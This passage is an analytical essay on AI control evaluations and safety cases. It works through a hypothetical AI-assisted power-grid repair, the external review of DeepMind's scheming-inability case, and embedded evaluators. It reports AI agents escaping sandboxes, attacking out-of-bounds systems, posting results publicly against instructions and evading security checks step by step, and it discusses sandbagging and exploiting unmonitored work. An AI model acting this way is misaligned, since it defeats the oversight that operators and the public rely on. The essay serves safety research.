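Evaluation awareness is another difference. Every time a Claude model did something severely harmful in Anthropic's hacking exercise, it had correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. The same model might behave better if it knew the targets were real, although the Mythos 5 incident is a reason not to count on that.

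The zeros in the last row are somewhat informative because Anthropic also ran a positive control, as Kaur recommends, using a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to cheat on tasks. That version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, so the scenario could detect at least some models that would attack. But the scenario was a simplified copy of the real event, and a zero does not rule out an attack under other conditions.

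### The sandbox as a stated condition of the experiment

Testers would do better to treat a sandbox's boundary as one of the conditions of the experiment, and to state it in detail, check it, and report it with the result. They usually treat the sandbox as a security measure and describe it in a line or two. For the simulated grid, they might instead state that agents can reach only the practice substations and a package store, that agents cannot contact one another, that monitors read every command, and that agents can make every repair with the permissions they have.

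Any of these claims can be false, and testers can check them all. Anthropic concluded that testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began, and watching the logs while they ran, would have helped to expose its problem sooner. A check at the start is not enough, because environments change. In July, OpenAI's rebuilt service had a working route to the internet within a day of the evaluations resuming. OpenAI now recommends that organisations continually use their own AI agents to attack the boundaries they rely on.

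If a claim turns out to be false, the testers can work out which runs it affected and report those under the actual conditions. They can't do this for a flaw that nobody has discovered. The most they can honestly say is how hard they looked for a way out and that they found none. That is why AISI argues that containment should hold even if a model tests its limits, and why it now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

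All these evaluations ran without some of the protections used in the public products, so they are a poor guide to how those products behave. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and instructions used in its coding product could reduce the rate of a model's attacks on out-of-bounds systems by a factor of more than 100.

The incident records also give developers a small set of real events for testing monitors, which AI control has mostly lacked. When Anthropic ran its safeguards on the records of its first three incidents, the safeguard designed to block dangerous actions by coding agents would have stopped two of them. Another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Three incidents are too few to estimate a miss rate, but they can reveal a weakness that simulated attacks did not.

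A monitor also has to be running. Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work rather than research work such as these evaluations.

On the grid, a gap like that could matter more than any error in the monitors' measured miss rate. The original estimate of 3% assumed that the monitors read everything. Suppose that in the real repair a fifth of the agents' work never reaches the monitors, and the engineers still miss 30% of the attacks hidden in it. Then

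$$q_{\text{real}} = 0.8 \times 3\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 8.4\%.$$

If an agent can tell which work is unmonitored and attacks only there, $q_{\text{real}}$ is 30%. The operator could look for gaps in monitoring by comparing the number of commands the monitors read each hour with the number the substations received.

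## Google DeepMind's safety case and its outside reviewers

Several of the 2026 incidents began with an unchecked assumption, such as that a test machine had no internet connection. In a safety case, an operator must write down such assumptions and defend them. The case starts with a *claim*, which for the grid might be that the agents will not deliberately cause a national blackout during the ten-day repair. The *evidence* might include the red team's record of 6 successes in 200 attacks. The *argument* is the reason the evidence supports the claim, for instance that the red team was at least as good at attacking as the agents will be. A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail, such as the engineers growing tired.

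The operator can answer that defeater by measuring how often tired engineers miss fake changes, or remove it by shortening their shifts. If some risk remains, the operator can estimate and openly accept it. The safety case is unfinished if any listed defeater has neither an answer nor an estimate.

### The argument that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They argued that the model was not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend). This meant they did not have to prove that its goals were good, which would have been harder. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) set out the argument and then looked for flaws in it.

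Let $H$ mean that the model can cause severe harm by scheming, $S$ that it can act as stealthily as the most skilled humans, and $A$ that it has basic situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of its own circumstances. The argument is then

$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

DeepMind supported the first premise, that a scheming model would need both stealth and situational awareness, with published work and an analogy to human employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. To support the second premise, the researchers tested the model on proxy tasks that required stealth or situational awareness, and inferred from its poor results that it lacked at least one of the two.

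The argument still works if the reader is wrong about one ability, because the model needs to lack only one of them, but it fails if the first premise is wrong. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth, 90% sure that it lacks awareness, and 80% sure that severe harm requires both. If the doubts about the two abilities are independent, the reader can be 99% sure that the model lacks at least one. The argument still supports only about 79% confidence in the conclusion, and perfect tests of the two abilities would raise that only to 80%.

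### Six people, one day a week

The six reviewers came from SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Between them they knew system safety, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case.

The outside reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method under which a safety case succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. People who write safety cases tend to look for reasons to believe them, so the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe. Each read the case alone and noted concerns before the group discussed them. They then checked the logic step by step, made their own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case is inadequate.

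The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard they thought appropriate for deciding whether to deploy a model. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or had published it only as research. If it was only research, some of the gaps they found matter much less.

DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. The main text of the review records no reply to the criticisms. The reviewers praised the case's clear structure and thoughtful tests, commended DeepMind for making the tests public, and called the case unusually explicit about its possible defeaters. They thought the gaps reflected the state of the field more than any failing specific to DeepMind.

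### Where the tested system ends

The safety case did not specify whether "the model" DeepMind had tested meant the language model alone or also its tools, its long-term memory and the safeguards around it. A model that fails a stealth test without memory of earlier sessions might do better with that memory.

DeepMind's safety case was also vague about where it applied. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. The case did not define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

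The case also had no expiry date. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a product more useful, so DeepMind will be trying to build abilities that the case relies on its models not having. Barrett and colleagues wanted the case to specify which observations would invalidate it.

### Severe harm without stealth

The reviewers tested the first premise by looking for disasters that had required no stealth. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty software, sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, the ordinary controls did not stop a bad change made through a privileged channel.

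CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both events were accidents, twelve years apart, so they do not show how easily someone could cause such damage on purpose. But if a careless employee can do this much damage, a model that intended it might not need the stealth of the most skilled humans. DeepMind's first premise therefore has little support, since the reviewers found that the evidence labelled "threat modelling and examples" was a short paragraph of analogy.

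### From a failed test to a missing ability

A model may do poorly on a test because it lacks the ability being tested, or because the test did not bring that ability out. The reviewers asked how much more likely each set of results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the stealth results gave moderate support to the claim that the model was not reliably stealthy on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack such stealth in deployment. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness.

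They declined to put numbers on this because the numbers would have been too subjective, but invented ones show how the same results can support one claim more strongly than another. Suppose a model with no talent for stealth has a 95% chance of failing every test. The chance is 20% for a model that is stealthy on tasks like these, and 60% for one that is stealthy in deployment, where it has more tools and more context. If the model fails every test, a reader who started at even odds on each claim would be 83% confident in the narrow claim, that the model is not stealthy on tasks like these, and 61% confident in the broad claim, that it is not stealthy in deployment.

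In the first counter-case, which builds on this, Barrett and colleagues argue that the awareness tests covered a narrow range, that the stealth tests were less independent of one another than a reader might assume from their number, and that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. They also argue that a behavioural test can never, by itself, support a decision this critical. The testers observed only the model's inputs and outputs, but the claim was about abilities inside it. Barrett and colleagues judge how critical a decision is by how severe the harm could be, how widely people are exposed to it and how well anyone could control it.

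They base this on experience in safety-critical industries and cite an earlier paper that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-wrote. Butler and Finelli's calculations for flight software independently support it where the acceptable risk is tiny. Where a 1% risk is acceptable, a few hundred black-box tests could be enough, provided they represent real use.

The other two counter-cases concern people and organisations. One is that DeepMind relied on human oversight without specifying how it worked, although an AI can act faster than an employee and produce more than anyone can check. The other is that industries such as aviation and nuclear power never accept product tests alone, but also want evidence about how the organisation builds and runs the product. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates this, since testing the model would not have revealed that OpenAI's staff would let the run continue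 after an alarm.

### Stating the assumptions and defending them

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) had already proposed that regulators make developers publish the assumptions behind their tests, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. If the justifications were inadequate, development would stop. For a model that already exists, they name three assumptions: that the testers have considered every route to harm, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that the testers have brought out everything the model can do.

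They consider a proxy task valid only if a model that fails it would also fail the dangerous task. Testers learn little from an agent's failure to break into a control room's network, for example, if the agent could do the damage with the access it already has.

As in their other 2024 paper, Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about tests for misuse by people than about tests of an AI acting on its own, where they don't yet see a way to justify a proxy. DeepMind's case partly follows their proposal. The company published its argument and some of the defeaters, but it did not estimate the risk that those defeaters left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

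The third assumption fails if a model underperforms on purpose. Anthropic's 2026 risk report discusses this possibility. Kumari describes two kinds of motive for it, which would affect a safety case like DeepMind's differently. A model that was merely reluctant to behave dishonestly might do badly on stealth tasks, which require deception, but normally on tests of situational awareness. A model that wanted its developers to release it, or to monitor it less, would have a reason to fail both.

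That second motive removes much of the protection that the "or" provides. Suppose a model has both abilities, and each set of tests has an independent 10% chance of missing one for ordinary reasons. The chance that the tests miss both is 1%. If there is also a 5% chance that the model deliberately fails everything, it becomes

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01 \approx 6\%.$$

### Which objections reach a control protocol

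A control evaluation assumes that the AI will attack, so the operator does not have to show that the AI lacks stealth or awareness. The CrowdStrike example therefore does not weaken the argument.

Doubts about ability still apply to the red team. If it attacked with the same model as the agents, and the model deliberately spoiled half of the attacks it could have completed, a true failure rate of 6% would be measured as 3%. Testers could check for this with Kaur's positive control, a protocol with a known weakness. The check would expose a model that spoiled every attack, but not one that spoiled attacks only where the testers knew of no weakness.

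The objection about boundaries is stronger for a protocol than for a model, because a protocol consists mostly of what surrounds the model. The grid operator's safety case would have to specify the version of each monitor, the number of engineers on each shift and the permissions of each agent. If any of these changed during the repair, the operator would need to know whether the case still held.

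Human oversight is a weakness in both kinds of case, but DeepMind assumed that it would work, whereas a control evaluation can measure how often it fails. The black-box objection is also weaker here because, although the agents and the AI monitors are black boxes, engineers can read the code that grants and revokes permissions and inspect a hard-wired limit on power cuts. The operator's evidence can therefore include analysis as well as tests.

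The reviewers also warn that a model already in use could weaken the defences that would later have to contain its successor, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much. A red team could easily overlook this. For example, if the operator had used an older AI model to write the monitoring software a year before the repair, the red team might test that software thoroughly without asking who wrote it.

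### Reviewers inside the companies

Barrett and colleagues worked almost entirely from published documents. Since the summer of 2026, AI companies have begun to host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work on the premises with access to internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face, because those events arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

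OpenAI tried a small version from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and the two found several weaknesses in how the company monitors its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. They gave the company a 61-page report. Only a broad summary was made public, and the researchers could not reveal what OpenAI had removed from it.

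In September, Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators, and on September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun work on those terms. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reported that six METR employees had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

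On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research would send six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, for which Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI presented the work as a complement to its own safety cases, and Transluce will be able to read some of the documentation behind them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes most of the other terms.

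| Evaluator | What it assesses | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Its findings, without a veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
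| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards good answers | Its findings |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Results on released models only. A board committee receives the full report |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

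Apollo's assignment is the closest to a review of a safety case. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by developers. At OpenAI, Apollo is testing four claims about subversion, meaning covert attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' controls. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

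### The dispute over access

Critics objected that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes were very narrow and that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI often approves the evaluators and chooses which staff they may speak to. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that none would check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

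OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

In early December, Apollo and OpenAI began arguing in public. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI took the assignment to cover only "one part of one model's training". Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, responded that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

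This matters more for some of the four claims than for others. To test whether one stage of training rewarded subversion, Apollo mainly needs the records of that stage. But the claim that models have never attempted subversion in internal use covers everything they have done inside the company. If there had been five attempts and the evaluators could read a random tenth of the records, they would have a 59% chance of seeing none of them. If OpenAI chose the tenth, finding no attempts would be even weaker evidence that there were none.

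Apollo and Transluce can at least publish such limits. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then treat each refusal as an unanswered defeater, much as Van Riper's list of restrictions let readers judge the results of Millennium Challenge.

The grid operator would have trouble fitting a review like this into ten days. The DeepMind review took about four months of one person's time, or roughly 80 working days, and covered only one round of criticism with no reply. Ten full-time reviewers would need eight of the ten days to do as much. But the permissions system, the monitors and the rules for human review do not depend on which flaw turns up, so outsiders could examine them years before an emergency. They could then spend the ten days reviewing the repair itself and checking whether the earlier tests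 resemble it.

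## A risk estimate for one decisive task, worked through

Outside reviewers can list the ways a safety case might be wrong, but the grid operator still needs a risk estimate that includes those doubts to decide whether to start the repair. A simple way to make one comes from the debate over whether particle accelerators could destroy the Earth.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let $a$ be the chance that the argument is sound, $r_{\text{sound}}$ the risk of catastrophe if it is, and $r_{\text{flawed}}$ the risk if it is not. The total risk is

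$$r_{\text{total}} = a\,r_{\text{sound}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{flawed}}.$$

Suppose a reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote an analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could make dangerous black holes, mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$ at a conference. The chance that physicists have overlooked something is far higher.

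Careful people do overlook things. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues also describe the safety report for an accelerator at Brookhaven in New York, which relied partly on the fact that the Earth and Moon had survived similar collisions in nature. The accelerator had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed.

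A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the formula must also include the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. For example, Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was still below one in a trillion per year.

### The grid's total

Suppose the red team has attacked an improved protocol in 300 independent simulated repairs and never succeeded. The zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of 1%, so the operator takes $q$ as 1% if the result carries over to the real grid. The operator thinks there is a 90% chance that it does, and that the safeguards would fail 20% of the time if it does not. If the AI is certain to attack, the chance of a deliberate blackout is

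$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.9\%.$$

These inputs are invented, but the arithmetic shows where further work would help. With 3,000 clean attacks instead of 300, the bound would fall to 0.1% and the total to about 2.1%, and no amount of testing would bring the total below 2%. With 300 attacks but 97% confidence in the carry-over, the total would fall to about 1.6%. Running ten times as many attacks would reduce the total about as much as raising that confidence by four percentage points.

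Using a 95% bound as a probability in this formula is a simplification. Replacing it with the best estimate of 0.33% from the section on flight software would give a total of 2.3%, leaving even less risk for extra tests to remove.

The 20% is the hardest input to defend. Ord and colleagues say the same of the corresponding term for particle accelerators, where few people would claim to have much idea of its value. The total is sensitive to it unless confidence in the carry-over is very high:

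| Chance that the result carries over | Total if safeguards otherwise fail 5% of the time | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 1.8% | 4.8% | 10.8% | 20.8% |
| 90% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 10.9% |
| 97% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

A capable saboteur makes the right-hand columns more plausible, because it would look for whichever assumption had failed and attack there.

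A mistake in the argument could also mean that the real risk is lower than estimated. Ord and colleagues point out that when an estimate is tiny, almost any other value is higher. This point is weaker at 1%, since a red team that knew far more than the agents could have made the test much too harsh. The operator can therefore count a result as carrying over whenever the real failure rate is 1% *or less*, so that the remaining 10% covers only mistakes that understate the risk.

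A second argument helps against this kind of doubt, even though it could be flawed too, if it fails independently of the first. The black-hole analysis that Mangano co-wrote has three arguments in sequence. The first is that the black holes in question would evaporate. If they didn't, they would need an implausible property to be dangerous on Earth when natural ones are not. If they also had that property, the fast-growing kind would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

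The grid operator could add the hard-wired limit on power cuts. Suppose there is a 90% chance that this limit keeps the risk to 1% even if the red-team result is uninformative. If the two arguments fail independently, there is a 1% chance that both fail, and the total risk falls to about 1.2%. The failures would not be independent if engineers had relied on the same faulty map of the network for both arguments.

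### Where the 90% could come from

One source of evidence is how often serious work turns out to be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many errors never lead to retraction, so the rate of serious flaws is higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

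Safety arguments about AI have a much shorter record, which includes a clear failure. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the live internet from a training run that was supposed to have no connection. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying its safety case had assumed that the model could not do this and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did flag this incident, but Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI then found other cases that its monitors had rated less serious than they were.

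One failure isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, because the rate also depends on how many safety cases held. But it makes 99% hard to defend for a new argument of this kind. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days later, calls rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star".

The operator could instead break the 90% into parts. The first section listed four ways a test can differ from real use: the task, the surroundings, the attacker and the safeguards. If the operator is 95% sure that each is close enough, and the four doubts are independent, the chance that all four are is about 81%, and the total risk rises to 4.5%. To reach 90% overall, the operator would have to be about 97.4% sure of each. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives a rule that holds even if the doubts are not independent: the doubt about a claim is no greater than the sum of the doubts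 about its parts, which here is 20%.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using a fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for hacking. The fragment had only seven components, but to be 95% confident in the whole they needed 99.3% confidence in each. They doubted that anyone could honestly claim that much confidence in a component that depends on judgements about the future. They noted that their fragment fails if any component does, and that separate arguments for the same claim might make the 95% target easier to reach.

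Someone still has to estimate the figure for each part. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, read one another's reasons and then revise. Barrett and colleagues tested a version in which language models play the experts, which makes the process easier to repeat and inspect. But the models can make the same mistake as one another, and the operator would have to exclude the suspected model from the panel.

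A structured procedure also doesn't make its output accurate. Barrett and colleagues compare a safety case to a weather forecast. A forecaster can claim 95% confidence in a forecast of sunshine if past forecasts of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20. Nobody has such a track record in judging whether the results of control evaluations would hold in a national emergency.

Even conventional software engineering lacked part of this evidence. Assessors often reason that good development work makes a program likely to be free of faults and therefore unlikely to fail. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed an experiment to test whether such confidence predicts failure-free operation.

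The closest track record for AI forecasts of this kind is OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4, most of which came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Those forecasts concerned ordinary chat, and the team had earlier models to compare with. A fivefold error in the grid's 1% estimate would matter more than anything we could learn from another thousand attacks.

### Predictions scored at each stage

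Before the dangerous part of the repair, the operator could record how often the experts are right by having them make 20 predictions, each with 90% confidence, about simulator tests and early maintenance work. An expert who is right only 70% of the time has about a 3.5% chance of getting 18 or more correct, so a score that high would be fair evidence against serious overconfidence, at least on similar questions.

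The safety case can also include predictions. Before the agents start on a group of substations, the operator could write down that the engineers will miss between 20% and 40% of the planted malicious changes, that the monitors will raise fewer than 30 false alarms a day, and that no agent will ask for access to a second substation. Suppose each prediction has a 90% chance of coming true if the test result carries over and a 60% chance if it does not. Each success then multiplies the odds that the result carries over by 1.5, so three successes would raise the operator's confidence from 90% to about 97% and lower the total risk estimate to 1.6%.

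A failed prediction changes the estimate more than a successful one. If the first prediction proved wrong, confidence would fall to 69% and the total risk would rise to 6.8%. The operator should therefore decide in advance what total would stop the work, because people will explain away a bad result in the middle of an emergency. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a formal way to revise confidence while a system is running.

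These figures assume that the three predictions are independent, which is doubtful if they concern the same shift of engineers. It would also be easy to choose predictions that are likely to come true even if the argument is unsound, and those provide almost no evidence.

### Splitting the repair into small steps

The operator could get more chances to learn by dividing the repair into steps that engineers can undo. They could keep the old software ready in each substation, begin where a failure would do little harm, and check each result before continuing. AI companies have adopted a similar approach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, from sandboxed research to use by employees to public release, with a safety review before each move to the next.

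OpenAI's long-running model, which staff withdrew from internal use in 2026 and later restored with limits, is the most detailed example so far. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, whereas this one kept trying. In one test, staff told it to report its results only on the company's internal chat. It spent about an hour getting out of its sandbox and then posted the results to a public software project.

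OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in the project's competition credited the model's idea. Little harm came of it, because the idea was only a better way to train a small language model. For every step that looks reversible, the grid operator would have to check whether reversing it would also undo its effects. Engineers can restore a substation's old software in minutes, for example, but that wouldn't take back information an agent had already sent elsewhere.

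In another incident, the model got past a security check through a series of actions that each looked acceptable. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. When staff replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the misses minor. The company had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since it restored access. These results are encouraging, but the replay was an easier test than a new failure would be, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards around those same incidents.

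Splitting the task greatly reduces the risk from a careless saboteur. Suppose the repair has ten stages, engineers can reverse all but the last, and the AI attacks once, during a randomly chosen stage. Nine times out of ten, engineers can repair the damage, so the chance of a national blackout falls from 2.9% to 0.29%.

This reduction does not apply to an AI that waits for the last stage, so the risk is still 2.9%. The operator also learns very little from the AI's good behaviour in the first nine stages. An operator might start with a 5% chance that the agents will attack early, 5% that they will wait and 90% that they will never attack. Nine clean stages rule out an early attack, but the chance that the agents are waiting rises slightly, to 5.3%. This is a small version of the problem of first critical tries. The operator's predictions would also all have come true, and loosening the safeguards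 in response would make the last stage more dangerous.

Some repairs do have a last stage that nobody can reverse. If the old and new software can't work together, every substation has to switch over at the same moment. Hidden faults in the earlier patches could also stay dormant until enough patches were in place. The limit of eight substations at a time protects the country's margin against a sudden attack, but not against faults that agents plant over time and trigger together.

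Stages also work only if people can stop in time. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke in. In the September incident, an alarm came within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but Mediafax reports that staff stopped the run only after about two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of the order, according to the Chinese technology site IThome. A person still has to give that order, and a power failure can spread across a network in minutes.

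### Many acts instead of one

The argument for many smaller acts, mentioned in the first section, comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, writing about proposals for one AI developer to make the world safe by forcibly shutting down all its rivals' projects. He agrees that uncontrolled AI development is dangerous and that the world needs to change course, but he objects to a single institution making that change on its own.

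Part of Critch's case concerns the effects of such a plan before anyone carries it out. Rivals who learn of it will be afraid and race to get there first. The developer will have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents, and they may come to distrust each other as the group grows. Once they have a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them. Critch also thinks the developer is wrong to assume it has to do everything itself. It could show outsiders what its technology can do and win their help with regulation, and several governments and companies could each put part of the solution in place. He accepts that coordinating them would be hard, but expects it to involve less extreme risks.

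One reply is that some tasks have deadlines. Critics of Critch's position argue that a plan that causes less harm itself can still leave people in more danger, because the original threat remains. They point to the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when American regulators blocked many tests. This prevented harm from bad tests, but the critics think the shortage of testing did much more harm. They also fear that extra steps would slow the most careful AI developers while the others carried on.

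Critch's point about doing everything alone applies to the grid repair, but his points about fear and racing hardly do, because the repair doesn't threaten any rivals. Before giving agents access to the whole network, the operator should ask how much of it neighbouring companies, equipment makers and retired engineers could repair. Out of thousands of substations, people might only need to repair enough of the most important ones that the agents couldn't black out the country with the rest.

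A deadline limits how much checking is worthwhile, as it does for any precaution. Suppose extra checks would raise confidence in the carry-over from 90% to 97%, and so lower the chance of sabotage by 1.3 percentage points. If sabotage and a late repair would be equally bad, the checks are worth doing only if they add less than 1.3 points to the chance of finishing too late. With ten days left, losing one day could easily add more than that. It would add almost nothing with a year left, which is why much of the value of Critch's approach depends on starting early.

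### The risk of not acting

A 2.9% chance of a national disaster may be acceptable if the alternative is worse. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares decisions about AI with the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, notes that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities because doing nothing is just another option. Engineers had warned against launching *Challenger*, and waiting would only have delayed the mission, whereas the country may lose its electricity if the grid operator waits.

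Let $d$ be the chance of successful sabotage, $f$ the chance that an honest repair fails or comes too late, and $w$ the chance that the network collapses if nobody attempts the repair. A saboteur could choose the worst moment and damage equipment, so let a deliberate blackout be $k$ times as bad as an ordinary collapse. The repair is then the better choice if

$$kd + (1-d)f < w.$$

With $d$ at 2.9%, $f$ at 10% and $k$ at 3, the left side is about 18%. The operator should therefore go ahead if engineers think the network has a 90% chance of collapsing if the software is left alone, but not if they think the chance is 10%.

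Lowering $d$ to 1.6% moves the threshold from about 18% to 15%, so raising confidence from 90% to 97% would change the decision only if $w$ lay between those two values. If the safeguards failed every time the test result did not carry over, $d$ would be 10.9% and the threshold about 42%, still well below 90%. In this example, the estimate of what happens without the repair matters more than the exact chance of sabotage.

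The operator should be just as suspicious of that estimate. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers very high probabilities just as it raises very low ones. Suppose the engineers put the chance of collapse at 95%, their analysis has an 80% chance of being right, and the chance of collapse is 5% if it is wrong. Then $w$ is 77%. An outside team that looked for mistakes in the diagnosis could be as useful as another red team.

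Other options may be better than letting the agents in or waiting. A planned shutdown of part of the network might do 20% as much harm as a national collapse, which is close to the repair's expected harm of 18%. Hospitals could prepare for the shutdown, and it would carry no risk of deliberate sabotage by an AI. Many people would reasonably prefer it to the repair, despite the slightly higher expected harm.

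The same 2.9% risk would be intolerable where not acting does little harm. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider. A disaster would have killed all 6.5 billion people alive at the time. To stay within that limit, the chance of disaster given a flawed safety argument would have to be below 0.15%, even if only one such argument in 10,000 had a serious flaw. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure. Leaving the collider switched off would have meant losing scientific knowledge but no lives, so nobody would have run it at a 2.9% risk of disaster.

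### Who bears the harm

The comparison so far has added everyone's losses together, which hides who bears them. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the harm from AI models in internal use to an aircraft on a test flight falling on people who were not passengers.

Suppose a neighbouring country shares power lines with the grid. An ordinary collapse would give it enough warning to disconnect, but a saboteur might be able to bring down both networks half the time. The repair would then expose the neighbour to a risk of about 1.5% for almost no benefit. Its government could reasonably object, even though the repair is clearly worthwhile for the operator's country. The operator could meet that objection by disconnecting the shared lines for the ten days, but it would lose imports that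 help keep its own network stable.

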